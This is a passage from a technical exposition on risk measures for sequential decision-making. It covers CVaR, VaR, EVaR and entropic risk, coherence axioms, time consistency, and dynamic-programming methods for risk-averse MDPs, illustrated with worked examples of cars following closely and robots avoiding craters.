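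The disagreement with expected utility theory extends beyond this one measure. Exponential utility satisfies translation invariance but not positive homogeneity. Logarithmic utility of wealth satisfies positive homogeneity but not translation invariance, because a fixed gift makes the agent wealthier and so less averse to a given bet. Only an agent whose utility is linear in return satisfies both axioms, and that agent is risk-neutral. So anyone who accepts the expected-utility reply and still wants a risk-averse agent has to reject at least one of the coherence axioms.

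### Quantiles and pooled risks

Engineers often state safety requirements as chance constraints, which require the probability that the return falls below some threshold to be at most α. Apart from ties, this is the same as requiring the VaR at level α to be at least that threshold. Such constraints ignore how far the return falls below the threshold. They can also be hard to optimize because, as Rockafellar points out, small changes in a decision may make the probabilities jump.

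VaR also violates subadditivity. Suppose that each of two independent robots has a 4% chance of losing 100. At the 5% level, each robot alone has a VaR loss of 0, because its chance of failing is below 5%. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR loss of 100. An agency that sets deposits by VaR would require 100 if the owner certified the robots together but nothing if they were certified separately.

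CVaR gives each robot a deposit of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Both robots fail in 0.16% of cases, and the remaining 4.84% of the worst 5% are single failures, so the pair needs

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2,$$

which is less than the 160 that the two would need separately.

VaR does even worse when a single fault, with a probability of 4%, makes both robots fail at once and lose a total of 200. The pair's VaR loss returns to 0, so the agency would ask for a smaller deposit from the owner whose robots always fail together. Under CVaR, the deposit rises from 103.2 to 160.

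### Mixtures of CVaR

Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that identifies every measure satisfying all six axioms. Each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels,

$$\rho(G) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\,\nu(d\alpha),$$

where the weights $\nu$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. They call these distortion risk metrics, and others know them as spectral risk measures. The equal mixture of the mean and the 5% CVaR, which reproduces Allais's choices, belongs to this family and gives close following a score of −43.55.

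Buchak's formula gives the same scores when utility equals return and the function $r$ is convex. With $r(p) = p^2$, for example, a policy's score is the expected value of the worse of two independent episodes. For close following, the score is 0.9801 × 10 − 0.0199 × 500, or about −0.15. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, point to strong connections between risk measures and the theory of preferences. One clear example is that requirements on a deposit lead to the same weighting by rank that Buchak defends.

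### Two ways to compute CVaR

The formula for CVaR as a maximum over a threshold $s$ comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. It makes it possible to compute CVaR without finding the VaR first. For the driving example at the 5% level, the quantity to maximize is

$$F(s) = s - 20\,\mathbb{E}[\max(s - G,\,0)].$$

When $s$ is between −500 and 10, only crashes fall short of it, so $F(s) = s - 20 \times 0.01\,(s + 500) = 0.8s - 100$. When $s$ is above 10, ordinary trips fall short as well, and $F(s) = 98 - 19s$. $F$ therefore rises until $s = 10$, which is the VaR, and falls afterwards. Its maximum value, −92, is the CVaR. In general, the slope of $F$ is $1 - P(G < s)/\alpha$ wherever the distribution has no jump, so $F$ rises until the probability of falling short reaches $\alpha$. Because $F$ is concave, any local maximum is also a global maximum.

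The 1999 paper assumes a distribution without jumps, so it does not cover the driving example. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to distributions made up of separate scenarios.

The other representation, called the dual, uses an imaginary adversary who may change the probabilities before the agent takes the average. The adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by any factor from 0 to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. At the 5% level, the largest factor is 20. The adversary therefore raises the crash probability from 1% to 20%, which leaves 80% for ordinary trips. The average becomes −92, the same as the CVaR.

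The two forms agree for a general reason. Let $\xi$ be the adversary's factor for each outcome. The adversary minimizes $\mathbb{E}[\xi G]$ subject to $0 \le \xi \le 1/\alpha$ and $\mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1$. If $s$ is the price attached to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, the problem becomes

$$\max_s \min_{0 \le \xi \le 1/\alpha} \left\{ s + \mathbb{E}[\xi\,(G - s)] \right\}.$$

The adversary's best response is to set $\xi = 1/\alpha$ where $G$ is below $s$ and $\xi = 0$ where $G$ is above $s$. Substituting this $\xi$ gives $s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(s - G, 0)]$, which is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression.

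Every coherent measure has a dual of this kind, and these measures differ only in which probabilities the adversary may choose. The adversary has no choice under the mean, while under the worst case it may put all the probability on any outcome possible under the model.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper also shows a case where the choice of measure makes no difference. They considered portfolios of large-company stocks, small-company stocks and government bonds, with normally distributed returns and a required average return. If that requirement is binding, minimizing variance, VaR or CVaR selects the same portfolio at the usual risk levels. The measures can select different portfolios when returns are skewed, as they are with rare crashes.

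### Robustness to a wrong model

By its dual representation, maximizing CVaR at level α is the same as maximizing the average outcome under the least favorable probabilities that are at most 1/α times the model's. A 5% CVaR therefore protects an agent that cares only about averages but suspects that its model understates some probabilities by a factor of up to 20. If the agent is worried about errors in the model rather than chance, α should rise as the model improves.

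An agent can be both risk-averse and unsure of its model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) shows that if the true probabilities may exceed the modeled ones by a factor of up to $K$, the least favorable CVaR at level $\alpha$ equals the ordinary CVaR at level $\alpha/K$. With $K = 2$, the 5% level becomes 2.5%, the adversary can raise the crash probability to 40%, and close following scores −194.

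Ni and Lai apply this rule to MDPs with a limit $K$ on the error in each transition, where it can understate the risk. Suppose a loss of 100 requires two mishaps in a row, each with a modeled probability of 10%, so the modeled probability of the loss is 1%. If each mishap may be twice as likely as modeled, the probability of the loss could be 4%, which would make its CVaR at the 5% level 80. The rule instead keeps the probability at 1% and uses the 2.5% level, which gives 40. Errors multiply along an episode, so the rule is safe only if $K$ limits the error over the whole episode.

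CVaR at level α multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, so it does little about very rare crashes. At the 5% level, a crash with a probability of one in a million is weighted as if its probability were at most 20 in a million. CVaR also doesn't protect against events that the model leaves out, because their probability is zero and multiplying it has no effect. If a simulator never has a pedestrian step out from behind a bus, no choice of α gives a car trained in it a reason to slow down beside a bus.

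Entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced, gives the adversary more freedom with rare events. It can be written as the entropic score minus a charge that depends on α, with θ chosen to make the result as high as possible:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\theta > 0}\left\{ -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta G}\big] - \frac{1}{\theta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \right\}.$$

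In the dual form of entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), the adversary may choose any probabilities $Q$ whose relative entropy from the model's probabilities $P$, $\sum Q \ln(Q/P)$, is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$. This limits the overall change in the probabilities instead of capping the factor by which each one can increase. At the 5% level, the adversary can raise the 1% crash probability to about 77%, which gives close following an EVaR of −382. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level.

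| Measure | Score for close following | Axioms it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus 0.0005 × variance | 3.61 | monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean minus semideviation | −45.6 | comonotone additivity |
| Entropic, θ = 0.001 | 3.37 | positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | subadditivity |
| CVaR at 5% | −92 | none |
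| Equal mixture of mean and 5% CVaR | −43.6 | none |
| EVaR at 5% | −382 | comonotone additivity |

The wide gap always returns 4, so it scores 4 on every measure, and the agent chooses it under all of them except VaR. If the crash probability falls to one in a million, the agent chooses close following under every measure in the table except EVaR. Under EVaR, the adversary can still raise that probability to about 26%, and making the crash a thousand times rarer only lowers this figure to about 17%. The agent would keep the wide gap unless the crash probability were below about $10^{-113}$. EVaR therefore protects against failures that are too rare to affect CVaR, but in this example it does so by behaving almost like the worst case.

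### Do the axioms suit robots?

Before stating the six axioms, Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money. They say this gives costs a tangible meaning, unlike the abstract penalties on deviation that are common in control engineering, and may help with insurance. The mathematics requires only a single scale on which returns add up, since otherwise adding a constant to a score would make no sense.

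Money is a natural scale for repairs and delays but a contentious one for injuries. A deposit may ensure that the owner can pay compensation for a death without making the compensation equal to the harm. Rockafellar describes a similar difficulty with losses in different units. To combine them, someone has to choose weights, whereas separate constraints allow tighter control of some losses than of others. An operator could, for example, measure repair bills with CVaR and separately limit the probability of a serious injury. The axioms would then apply to each scale separately and would not determine how much money to give up for fewer injuries.

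Subadditivity handles shared faults correctly when the joint loss is the sum of the separate losses. For the two robots with a common fault, the CVaR deposit of 160 equals the sum of the separate deposits, so the owner gets no discount for diversification that doesn't exist. But the separate deposits can be too small in total when one failure makes another worse. Suppose each robot is the other's backup, and a joint failure costs 500 instead of 200. The pair then needs a deposit of 400. This doesn't violate subadditivity, because the axiom applies to the sum of two returns, and the joint loss is no longer the sum of the separate losses. An agency that certified the robots one at a time, and relied on the axiom to keep the total at or below 160, would be 240 short.

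Law invariance also needs care, because a law-invariant measure gives the same score to any two robots with the same distribution of returns, even if they fail in different circumstances. Suppose an owner already has a robot that loses 100 in a particular 4% of circumstances. Adding a second robot that loses 100 in exactly those circumstances raises the deposit at the 5% level from 80 to 160. Adding one that loses 100 in a separate 4% raises it only to 100. An agency that wants to discourage shared faults therefore has to apply the measure to the fleet's total return.

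Majumdar and Pavone doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit low-level control. They imagine a humanoid robot with one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The robot can't perform the two tasks, staying upright and watching the target, separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their individual risks would mean. They leave open whether to drop the two axioms for such tasks or replace them with others.

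## Why a tail objective can reverse its own plans

The axioms for risk measures concern a single judgement, but an agent can judge its plan again partway through an episode. If it uses CVaR, it may then reject the plan it first judged best. An objective is time consistent if a plan judged best now will still be judged best when its later steps arrive. The average return is time consistent, but CVaR isn't if the agent applies it to the whole return at the start and then reapplies it at the same risk level to the remaining return.

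### A plan that the agent abandons

Gagne and Dayan (2021) give a small example in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. An agent starts in state A. Going left always gives −4. Going right gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B, going right always gives 0, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

| Plan | Possible returns, seen from A | CVaR at α = 0.1, from A | CVaR at α = 0.1, from B |
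|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then left | −2 (0.01), 1 (0.09), 2 (0.9) | 0.7 | −2 |
| Right, then right | 0 (0.1), 2 (0.9) | 0 | 0 |

From A, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those that pass through B. If the agent plans to go left at B, these outcomes average (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.7. If it plans to go right, they average 0. The agent therefore sets out intending to go right and then, at B, left.

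Suppose the agent reaches B. From there, the worst 10% of outcomes after going left are all −2, so left now scores −2 and right scores 0. The agent goes right and abandons its plan.

At B, the agent has learned nothing new about the gamble, only that it missed the 2. It changes its mind because the tail has changed. The tail measured from A included everything that could happen at B, good or bad, while the tail measured from B includes only the worst tenth of that, which is 1% of the original outcomes. The agent ends up with a plan that has a lower CVaR from A and a lower average (1.80 against 1.87) than its original plan.

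Both plans share a 90% chance of 2, and removing that shared prize reverses their ranking. This reversal violates the independence axiom, as Allais's choices do. The example illustrates the complaint that agents who violate the axiom choose badly in multi-stage problems.

### Why the average and the worst case escape

The average return from A is the average of the averages at the states that can follow:

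$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid S_1]\big].$$

Raising the average at B by 0.7 raises the average at A by 0.07, whatever happens elsewhere, so the choice with the highest average at B is also best for the whole plan. The worst case works similarly, because the worst outcome from A is the lowest of the next states' worst outcomes. Under CVaR, however, the weight of an outcome at B depends on how many outcomes elsewhere are worse.

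An agent that maximizes its worst case can still reverse its plan when two plans tie. If missing B led to −5 instead of 2, both plans would have a worst case of −5 from A, so the agent could pick either. If it picked the plan to go left at B, it would change its mind on arrival. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) states in general terms that at least one of the best plans always remains best at later steps, but others may not.

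*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only law-invariant risk measures that avoid plan reversals are the entropic risk measure and its two limits, the average and the worst case. Of these, only the average and the worst case are also coherent. An agent that maximizes the average of some other utility function can also keep its plans, provided that it applies the function to the total return, including rewards already collected.

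### Keeping the risk level fixed

One response is to accept the reversals. In the method Gagne and Dayan call fixed CVaR, the agent applies the same α at every state to the distribution of the remaining return. The method is simple, and they took it from distributional reinforcement learning.

The harm from these reversals depends partly on whether the agent foresees them. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) distinguishes naive agents, who expect to follow their current plan, from sophisticated ones, who anticipate their own changes of mind. Suppose going left at A yielded 0.5 instead of −4. A naive agent would compare 0.5 with 0.7, go right, and then abandon its plan at B, ending up with a policy worth 0 from A. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and go left for the 0.5. Neither would get the 0.7 available to an agent that could keep to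 its plan.

Safety limits have the same weakness. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) warns that a plan may satisfy a CVaR limit at the start but violate it when evaluated again later. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) calls the resulting behavior irrational, and notes that limits assessed only from the start are popular in robotics.

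### Committing to the first judgement

With precommitted CVaR, the agent keeps to the judgement it made at A by changing α at each later state. The new α is the share of that state's outcomes that belongs to the original tail. At B that share is 100%, so α rises from 0.1 to 1. CVaR at α = 1 is the mean, which is 0.7 for left and 0 for right, so the agent goes left as planned.

The dual representation gives the same rule. At A, the adversary multiplies the probability of B by ξ = 10, so the new α is αξ = 0.1 × 10 = 1. The probability-weighted average of the new values of α always equals the old one, here 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so α acts as a budget that the agent divides among the states it might reach.

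Most of the budget goes to the unlucky states, so the committed agent becomes bolder after bad luck. Gagne and Dayan show this in a simulated grid, where an agent starts in the top left corner. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2, and falling off the bottom gives −15. Either move may push the agent down a row, but moving right is twice as likely to do so. At α = 0.18, the committed agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row. If it had started in the bottom row with the same α, it would have headed left. The agent with fixed CVaR first heads right but turns back after slipping down a row.

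Good luck has the opposite effect. A companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), simulates a journey past a lava pit. The committed agent takes a fairly risky route at first, then stays farther from the pit once it has survived. Gagne and Dayan call this an inverted house-money effect, because in the usual house-money effect gamblers take more risks with their winnings.

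An agent with a fixed threshold for its total return can seem to do the reverse, because past winnings make it indifferent to later losses that leave it above the threshold. But larger losses still count, and these are now a smaller and more extreme part of the possible outcomes.

Whether this agent is time consistent depends on the definition. Gagne and Dayan say it is, because it does what it planned. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, sets a stricter condition, that optimal decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. The committed agent violates this condition, since it goes left at B only because of the 2 it might have received. Shapiro adds that a policy that violates the condition can still be carried out. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse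 Stochastic Programs*, call the general principle of never revising a plan rather vague, because it doesn't specify which criterion to use at later stages.

The economist Mark Machina defended letting such scenarios matter. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* reports his argument that later preferences should take account of risks the agent has already borne, and that they then never conflict with the plan. On this view, someone who bore a 10% chance of missing the 2, and missed it, is in a different position from someone who started at B.

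*Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) says that whether to commit to a plan or anticipate one's own reversals depends partly on whether commitment is plausible. People often struggle to commit, but software can store the current α and use it. For a machine, the harder question is therefore whether its designers should want it to commit.

### Nesting the measure at every step

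The remaining approach is to build the later judgements into the first one. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, developed it for MDPs. For three steps, nested CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[R_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R_2 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[R_3 \mid S_2]\,\big|\,S_1\big]\Big].$$

The agent works backwards, replacing everything that can happen after a state with that state's score. At B in the first example, left scores −2 and right scores 0. From A, right-then-left therefore also scores −2, so the agent never forms the plan it would later abandon.

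Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, define the form of consistency that nesting achieves. If two reward streams are identical up to some time, and one scores at least as well as the other from then on, it must also score at least as well from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under a few basic conditions, every measure with this property has the nested form.

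Gagne and Dayan's second problem shows what it can cost. They add a 10% chance that either action at B leads to a new state, D. From D, the agent gets 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to E, where it gets −5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the backward calculation goes as follows:

- At E, the worst 10% of outcomes is the −5, so E scores −5.
- At D, the worst 10% is moving to E, so D scores −5.
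- At B, the worst 10% is moving to D, so B scores −5 whichever action the agent takes.
- At A, the worst 10% after going right is moving to B, so going right scores −5.

The agent therefore goes left and takes the certain −4. Going right twice would have given it 2 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.0999 and −5 with probability 0.0001. That policy has a mean of about 1.80 and, computed once from A, a CVaR of −0.005 at the 10% level.

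Each application of CVaR lets the adversary multiply a probability by up to 10, so four applications in a row can multiply it by 10,000. In the nested score, a loss with a probability of one in 10,000 therefore counts as certain. If a single draw decided the same returns with the same probabilities, the score would be −0.005. Nested CVaR can thus give different scores to the same distribution of returns, which violates law invariance. Benyamine and colleagues add that nested scores can depend on the order in which rewards arrive, which makes them harder to interpret.

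Nesting also prevents good and bad luck from canceling out over time. In the companion paper, Gagne and Dayan consider a chain of four stages, each of which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, one stage has a CVaR of −1. The CVaR of the four-stage total is 0.88, because several losses in one run are unlikely, but the nested score is −4, the result of losing every stage. Similarly, close following in the driving example has a nested score of −92 per trip at the 5% level, however many trips the agent makes, so the agent never makes the switch to close following at 14,000 trips.

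Nesting is sometimes less cautious than computing CVaR once from the start. Suppose an agent receives 1 if it survives three steps, each with a 5% chance of death. At α = 0.3, nesting divides the chance of death at each step by 0.3, raising it to 16.7%, so the nested value is 0.833³ = 0.58. The CVaR computed from the start is only 0.52, because α falls from 0.30 to 0.26 and then 0.22 as the committed agent survives the first two steps. The nested score becomes extreme when a loss requires a chain of unlikely steps, or when the agent adds up many separate risks.

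Haskell and colleagues cite arguments that nested measures are hard to elicit and justify, and don't match what decision makers mean by acceptable risk. A person can set a limit on how bad the worst 5% of journeys may be, but setting one for the 5% CVaR of a 5% CVaR is much harder, and the answer depends on how finely the modeler divides the journey.

Nested risk measures may suit uncertainty about a model's parameters better than randomness in outcomes. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) averages over that randomness but applies a nested risk measure to the unknown parameters, updating the agent's beliefs at every step. The agent can then become less cautious as it gathers evidence.

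### A car partway through its journey

The driving example shows how the three approaches differ. Suppose a traffic jam early in the trip has a 5% chance of occurring and would lower the return by 20. The car then chooses between close following and the wide gap for the rest of the trip, with the same returns as before.

| Approach at α = 0.05 | On a clear road | After the jam | CVaR from the start | Mean |
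|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | wide gap | wide gap | −16 | 3.0 |
| Precommitted | wide gap | close following | −15.1 | 3.05 |
| Nested | wide gap | wide gap | −16 | 3.0 |
| Risk-neutral | close following | close following | −108.2 | 3.9 |

At the start, the worst 5% of trips are the ones with a jam, so the best plan maximizes their average. That plan is to follow closely after a jam, which averages 4.9 − 20 = −15.1 instead of 4 − 20 = −16. The committed car keeps to this plan and accepts a 1% chance of a crash because it is already late. The car with fixed CVaR makes the same plan at the start but drops it after the jam, because close following then scores −112.

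This reversal makes the road safer, but a reversal can also make it more dangerous. Suppose the crash probability is one in a million. The plan made at the start is still to keep the wide gap on a clear road, because the extra 6 from following closely falls outside the tail and doesn't affect the score, while a crash would fall inside it. Once the road is clear, a car with fixed CVaR scores following closely at 9.99 and keeping the wide gap at 4, so it closes the gap.

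Growing bolder after bad luck is a sensible use of the budget if the designer cares about the worst journeys as a whole and the same person bears all the losses. Once a trip is certain to be among the worst 5%, extra caution that lowers its average outcome makes the worst trips worse on average. The argument is weaker for cars because close following also endangers other road users, who have no reason to accept more danger just because the car was delayed in a jam.

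The car's behavior also depends too much on when the episode starts. If its software restarted after the jam, α would return to 5% and the car would keep the wide gap, even though the road and traffic were the same. The committed car follows closely after a jam only if jams affect fewer than about 5.9% of trips. If they affected 10%, α after a jam would be only 0.5 and the car would keep the wide gap.

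Nesting avoids both problems here and lowers the average return by 0.05. But a real car makes many decisions a minute. If a crash requires five successive events, each with a probability of 5%, its probability is about one in 3.2 million, yet nested CVaR at the 5% level treats it as certain.

### Choosing the later measures to fit the plan

Shapiro and Li suggest another way to obtain consistency, by choosing the later risk measures to suit a given policy. They prove that this is possible for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats. The later measures subtract the policy's own costs and consider only events in which the policy does no worse than the alternative. Shapiro and Li note that these measures depend on the policy and are not law invariant.

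The construction works for both policies in the driving example, so it can provide this kind of consistency for a bad policy as easily as for a good one. Close following does better than the wide gap whenever there is no crash, so measures based only on those trips make it optimal at every stage. Measures based only on crashes do the same for the wide gap, which does better in a crash. The condition in the proof compares costs one step at a time, so a policy that slightly lowers the current cost but causes a disaster later can satisfy it.

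Shapiro and Li also show that, under mild technical conditions, an arbitrarily small contamination of the probabilities can change a law-invariant coherent measure by any amount but barely changes VaR. Suppose a trip always returns 4, and a faulty record adds a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million. The 5% CVaR falls from 4 to −196, while the VaR stays at 4. They suggest considering VaR when this kind of robustness matters.

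VaR is this stable only because it ignores how severe the rarest outcomes are, including crashes. The size of the effect also depends on losses being unbounded. If the designer limits the worst return to −500, the same one-in-a-million error lowers the CVaR only from 4 to 3.99.

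## Computing a policy that is best in the tail

A standard calculation finds the plan with the best average return, even in large problems. It fails for static CVaR, which is applied once, from the start, to the return of the whole episode. Two well-known replacements add a variable to the state. One works, but the other was found to be wrong eight years after it was published.

### Working backwards

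Dynamic programming solves a sequential problem from the end. At the last step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it is the action with the highest expected sum of the reward and the value of the next state, and so on back to the start:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\big].$$

With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, there are $4^{5000}$ ways to assign an action to every state at every step, but the backward calculation needs only about 2 million multiplications.

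The saving depends on the tower property, the same rule about averages of averages that makes the mean time-consistent. With it, a single number can summarize everything that can happen after a state. That number doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state, so the best policy can ignore the past.

The best action for CVaR can depend on the rewards collected so far as well as the current state, so one number per state isn't enough to choose it. Listing a separate action for every possible history is infeasible, because with ten possible next states at each step there are $10^{20}$ histories after 20 steps.

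### The exception: exponential utility

Howard and Matheson showed in 1972 that backward calculation also works for exponential utility. It works because $e^{-\theta(x+y)} = e^{-\theta x}e^{-\theta y}$. Rewards already collected multiply the expected utility of every available action by the same positive factor, so they don't change which action is best.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) writes out the recursion for a given policy. If the agent is risk-averse and chooses the best action in each state, it becomes

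$$V_t(s) = \max_a\left\{ -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\theta\,[\,r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')\,]} \right\}.$$

In Gagne and Dayan's example with θ = 1, going right at B scores 0 and going left scores −0.07. Seen from A, planning to go right at B scores 1.51 and planning to go left scores 1.47, so right is better at both points. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes this as the principle of optimality, which means that some policy is best for every subproblem as well as for the whole. According to the survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), researchers have also studied the entropic measure in problems with continuous states and in problems with partially observed states.

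Discounting makes the agent less averse to risk as the episode goes on. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so the agent treats a risk to that reward as if its risk parameter were $\theta\gamma^t$ instead of $\theta$.

Suppose the driver in the invented example has θ = 0.001 and discounts each successive trip by a factor of 0.99. Close following scores higher than the wide gap once the effective θ falls below about 0.00063. The best plan is therefore to keep the wide gap for 47 trips and follow closely after that, although the road and the crash probability stay the same. If the driver re-evaluates before the 48th trip, θ is back at 0.001 and the wide gap scores higher again.

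*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) reports this loss of time consistency and suggests that the best action then depends on the costs incurred so far. But if the agent evaluates the total cost from the start, past costs factor out, so the agent only has to keep track of how many steps have passed.

The alternative is to reapply the entropic measure at every step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) points out that this guarantees a best policy that is the same at every step. The driver would keep the wide gap on every trip. However, the resulting nested score no longer measures the risk of the total discounted return.

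### Adding the running total to the state

For CVaR, Bäuerle and Ott (2011) recovered dynamic programming by adding one variable to the state. Their method uses the formula for CVaR as a maximum over a threshold, written $z$ here because $s$ now stands for a state:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z\left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-G,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The policy and the threshold are both chosen to maximize the same score, so they can be chosen in either order. For a fixed threshold $z$, the agent minimizes the expected shortfall below $z$. Dynamic programming can do this if the state also records how much of the threshold remains. This remainder, $y$, starts at $z$ and becomes $(y - r)/\gamma$ after a reward $r$. The agent needs no other memory. After solving this problem for each $z$, one picks the $z$ with the highest score.

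*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) presents a one-step problem small enough to check by hand. An agent starts in State 1 or State 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In State 1, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The risk level is 0.5.

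If the agent gambles, the worst half of outcomes consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half consists of the starts in State 1, and the CVaR is 0. The sure 0 is therefore better by CVaR, although the gamble has a higher mean (25 versus 5).

Bäuerle and Ott's method gives the same answer. In State 1, the sure 0 has a smaller expected shortfall than the gamble for thresholds between −50 and about 33, and a larger one above that. The overall score rises to its maximum of 0 at $z = 0$, stays there until $z = 10$ and then falls. The agent reaches this maximum by taking the sure 0.

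The score is concave in $z$ for a fixed policy, but it may not be when the policy changes with $z$. In the example, the slope of the score rises from −1 to −0.4 at $z = 33.3$, where the best action changes. In other problems such a bend can create a second peak, so a search for the best $z$ has to cover the whole range.

### A Bellman operator for long horizons

A Bellman operator performs one round of the backward calculation, turning a table of values into an improved table. In problems without a final step, this round repeats until the values settle. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* identifies two practical weaknesses in Bäuerle and Ott's operator.

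The enlarged problem has no rewards along the way, only a shortfall at the end, so a learning agent gets little guidance about which action helped. Without rewards, the operator sets each state's value to γ times the expected value of the next state. A table of zeros satisfies this equation, and the calculation converges to zeros from any table of bounded values. The true values are unbounded, because the shortfall grows with the threshold, and the calculation is guaranteed to reach them only from a restricted class of starting functions.

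The 2026 paper's solution is to credit each reward immediately with the reduction in shortfall that it brings:

$$\max(z,\,0) - \max(z - r,\,0).$$

If 10 units of the threshold remain, a reward of 4 earns a credit of 4, and a reward of 15 earns a credit of 10. The discounted credits add up to the initial shortfall minus the final shortfall. The initial shortfall is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The values are now bounded, and the calculation converges to the correct values from any bounded initial estimates.

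The remaining threshold is a continuous number, so a computer has to round it to a grid. The paper proves that the resulting error in CVaR is at most $\gamma/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$ times the grid spacing. Guaranteeing a small error therefore requires a very fine grid when α is small and the horizon is long. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the multiplier is 1,980. If rewards can be as large as 10 per step, thresholds range from −1,000 to 1,000, and guaranteeing an error below 1 takes about 4 million grid points per state.

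In practice a coarser grid may be enough. The paper tests the method on a simulated robot that receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. With 5,000 grid points, the robot entered fewer craters as α fell, switching from a corridor to a longer, safer route at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6. The map was small enough for a table to hold every value, so the tests don't show how well the method works on a problem as large as driving.

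### Adding the risk level to the state

The running total has no natural limits, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. Chow, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, therefore proposed adding the current risk level to the state. They started from a result by Pflug and Pichler for a fixed policy. If $p_s$ is the probability that the next state is $s$, then

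$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(G \mid s).$$

Here $\zeta_s$ is the adversary's new probability for state $s$, which is at most $p_s/\alpha$. The risk level changes by the rule that a committed agent uses.

Chow and colleagues extended this formula from evaluating a policy to finding the best one, by letting the agent choose the best action for each combination of state and risk level. They claimed that repeating the calculation leads to the best CVaR, with an error that depends on how finely the risk levels are divided, and that a single run gives the best policy for every risk level and every starting state. They demonstrated the method by planning paths on a grid with thousands of states. Several other groups later built on it.

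### A maximum and a minimum in the wrong order

A policy's CVaR is its average outcome under the worst probabilities the adversary can choose. The best CVaR is therefore a maximum over policies of a minimum over probabilities, with the agent choosing its policy before the adversary chooses the probabilities. Chow and colleagues' calculation reverses this order, so the agent picks the best action for probabilities the adversary has already chosen. Choosing last can't hurt the agent, so the result can be too high but never too low. They assumed that the two orders give the same value.

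Hau and colleagues proved that they don't. In their one-step problem, the adversary chooses how much probability to put on State 1, from 0 to 1:

| Probability on State 1 | Score with the gamble | Score with the sure 0 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The CVaR of each policy is the lowest score in its column, −14 for the gamble and 0 for the sure 0, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. Chow and colleagues' method instead takes the lowest number in the last column, which is 4. (Probabilities between those in the table don't give lower values in any column.)

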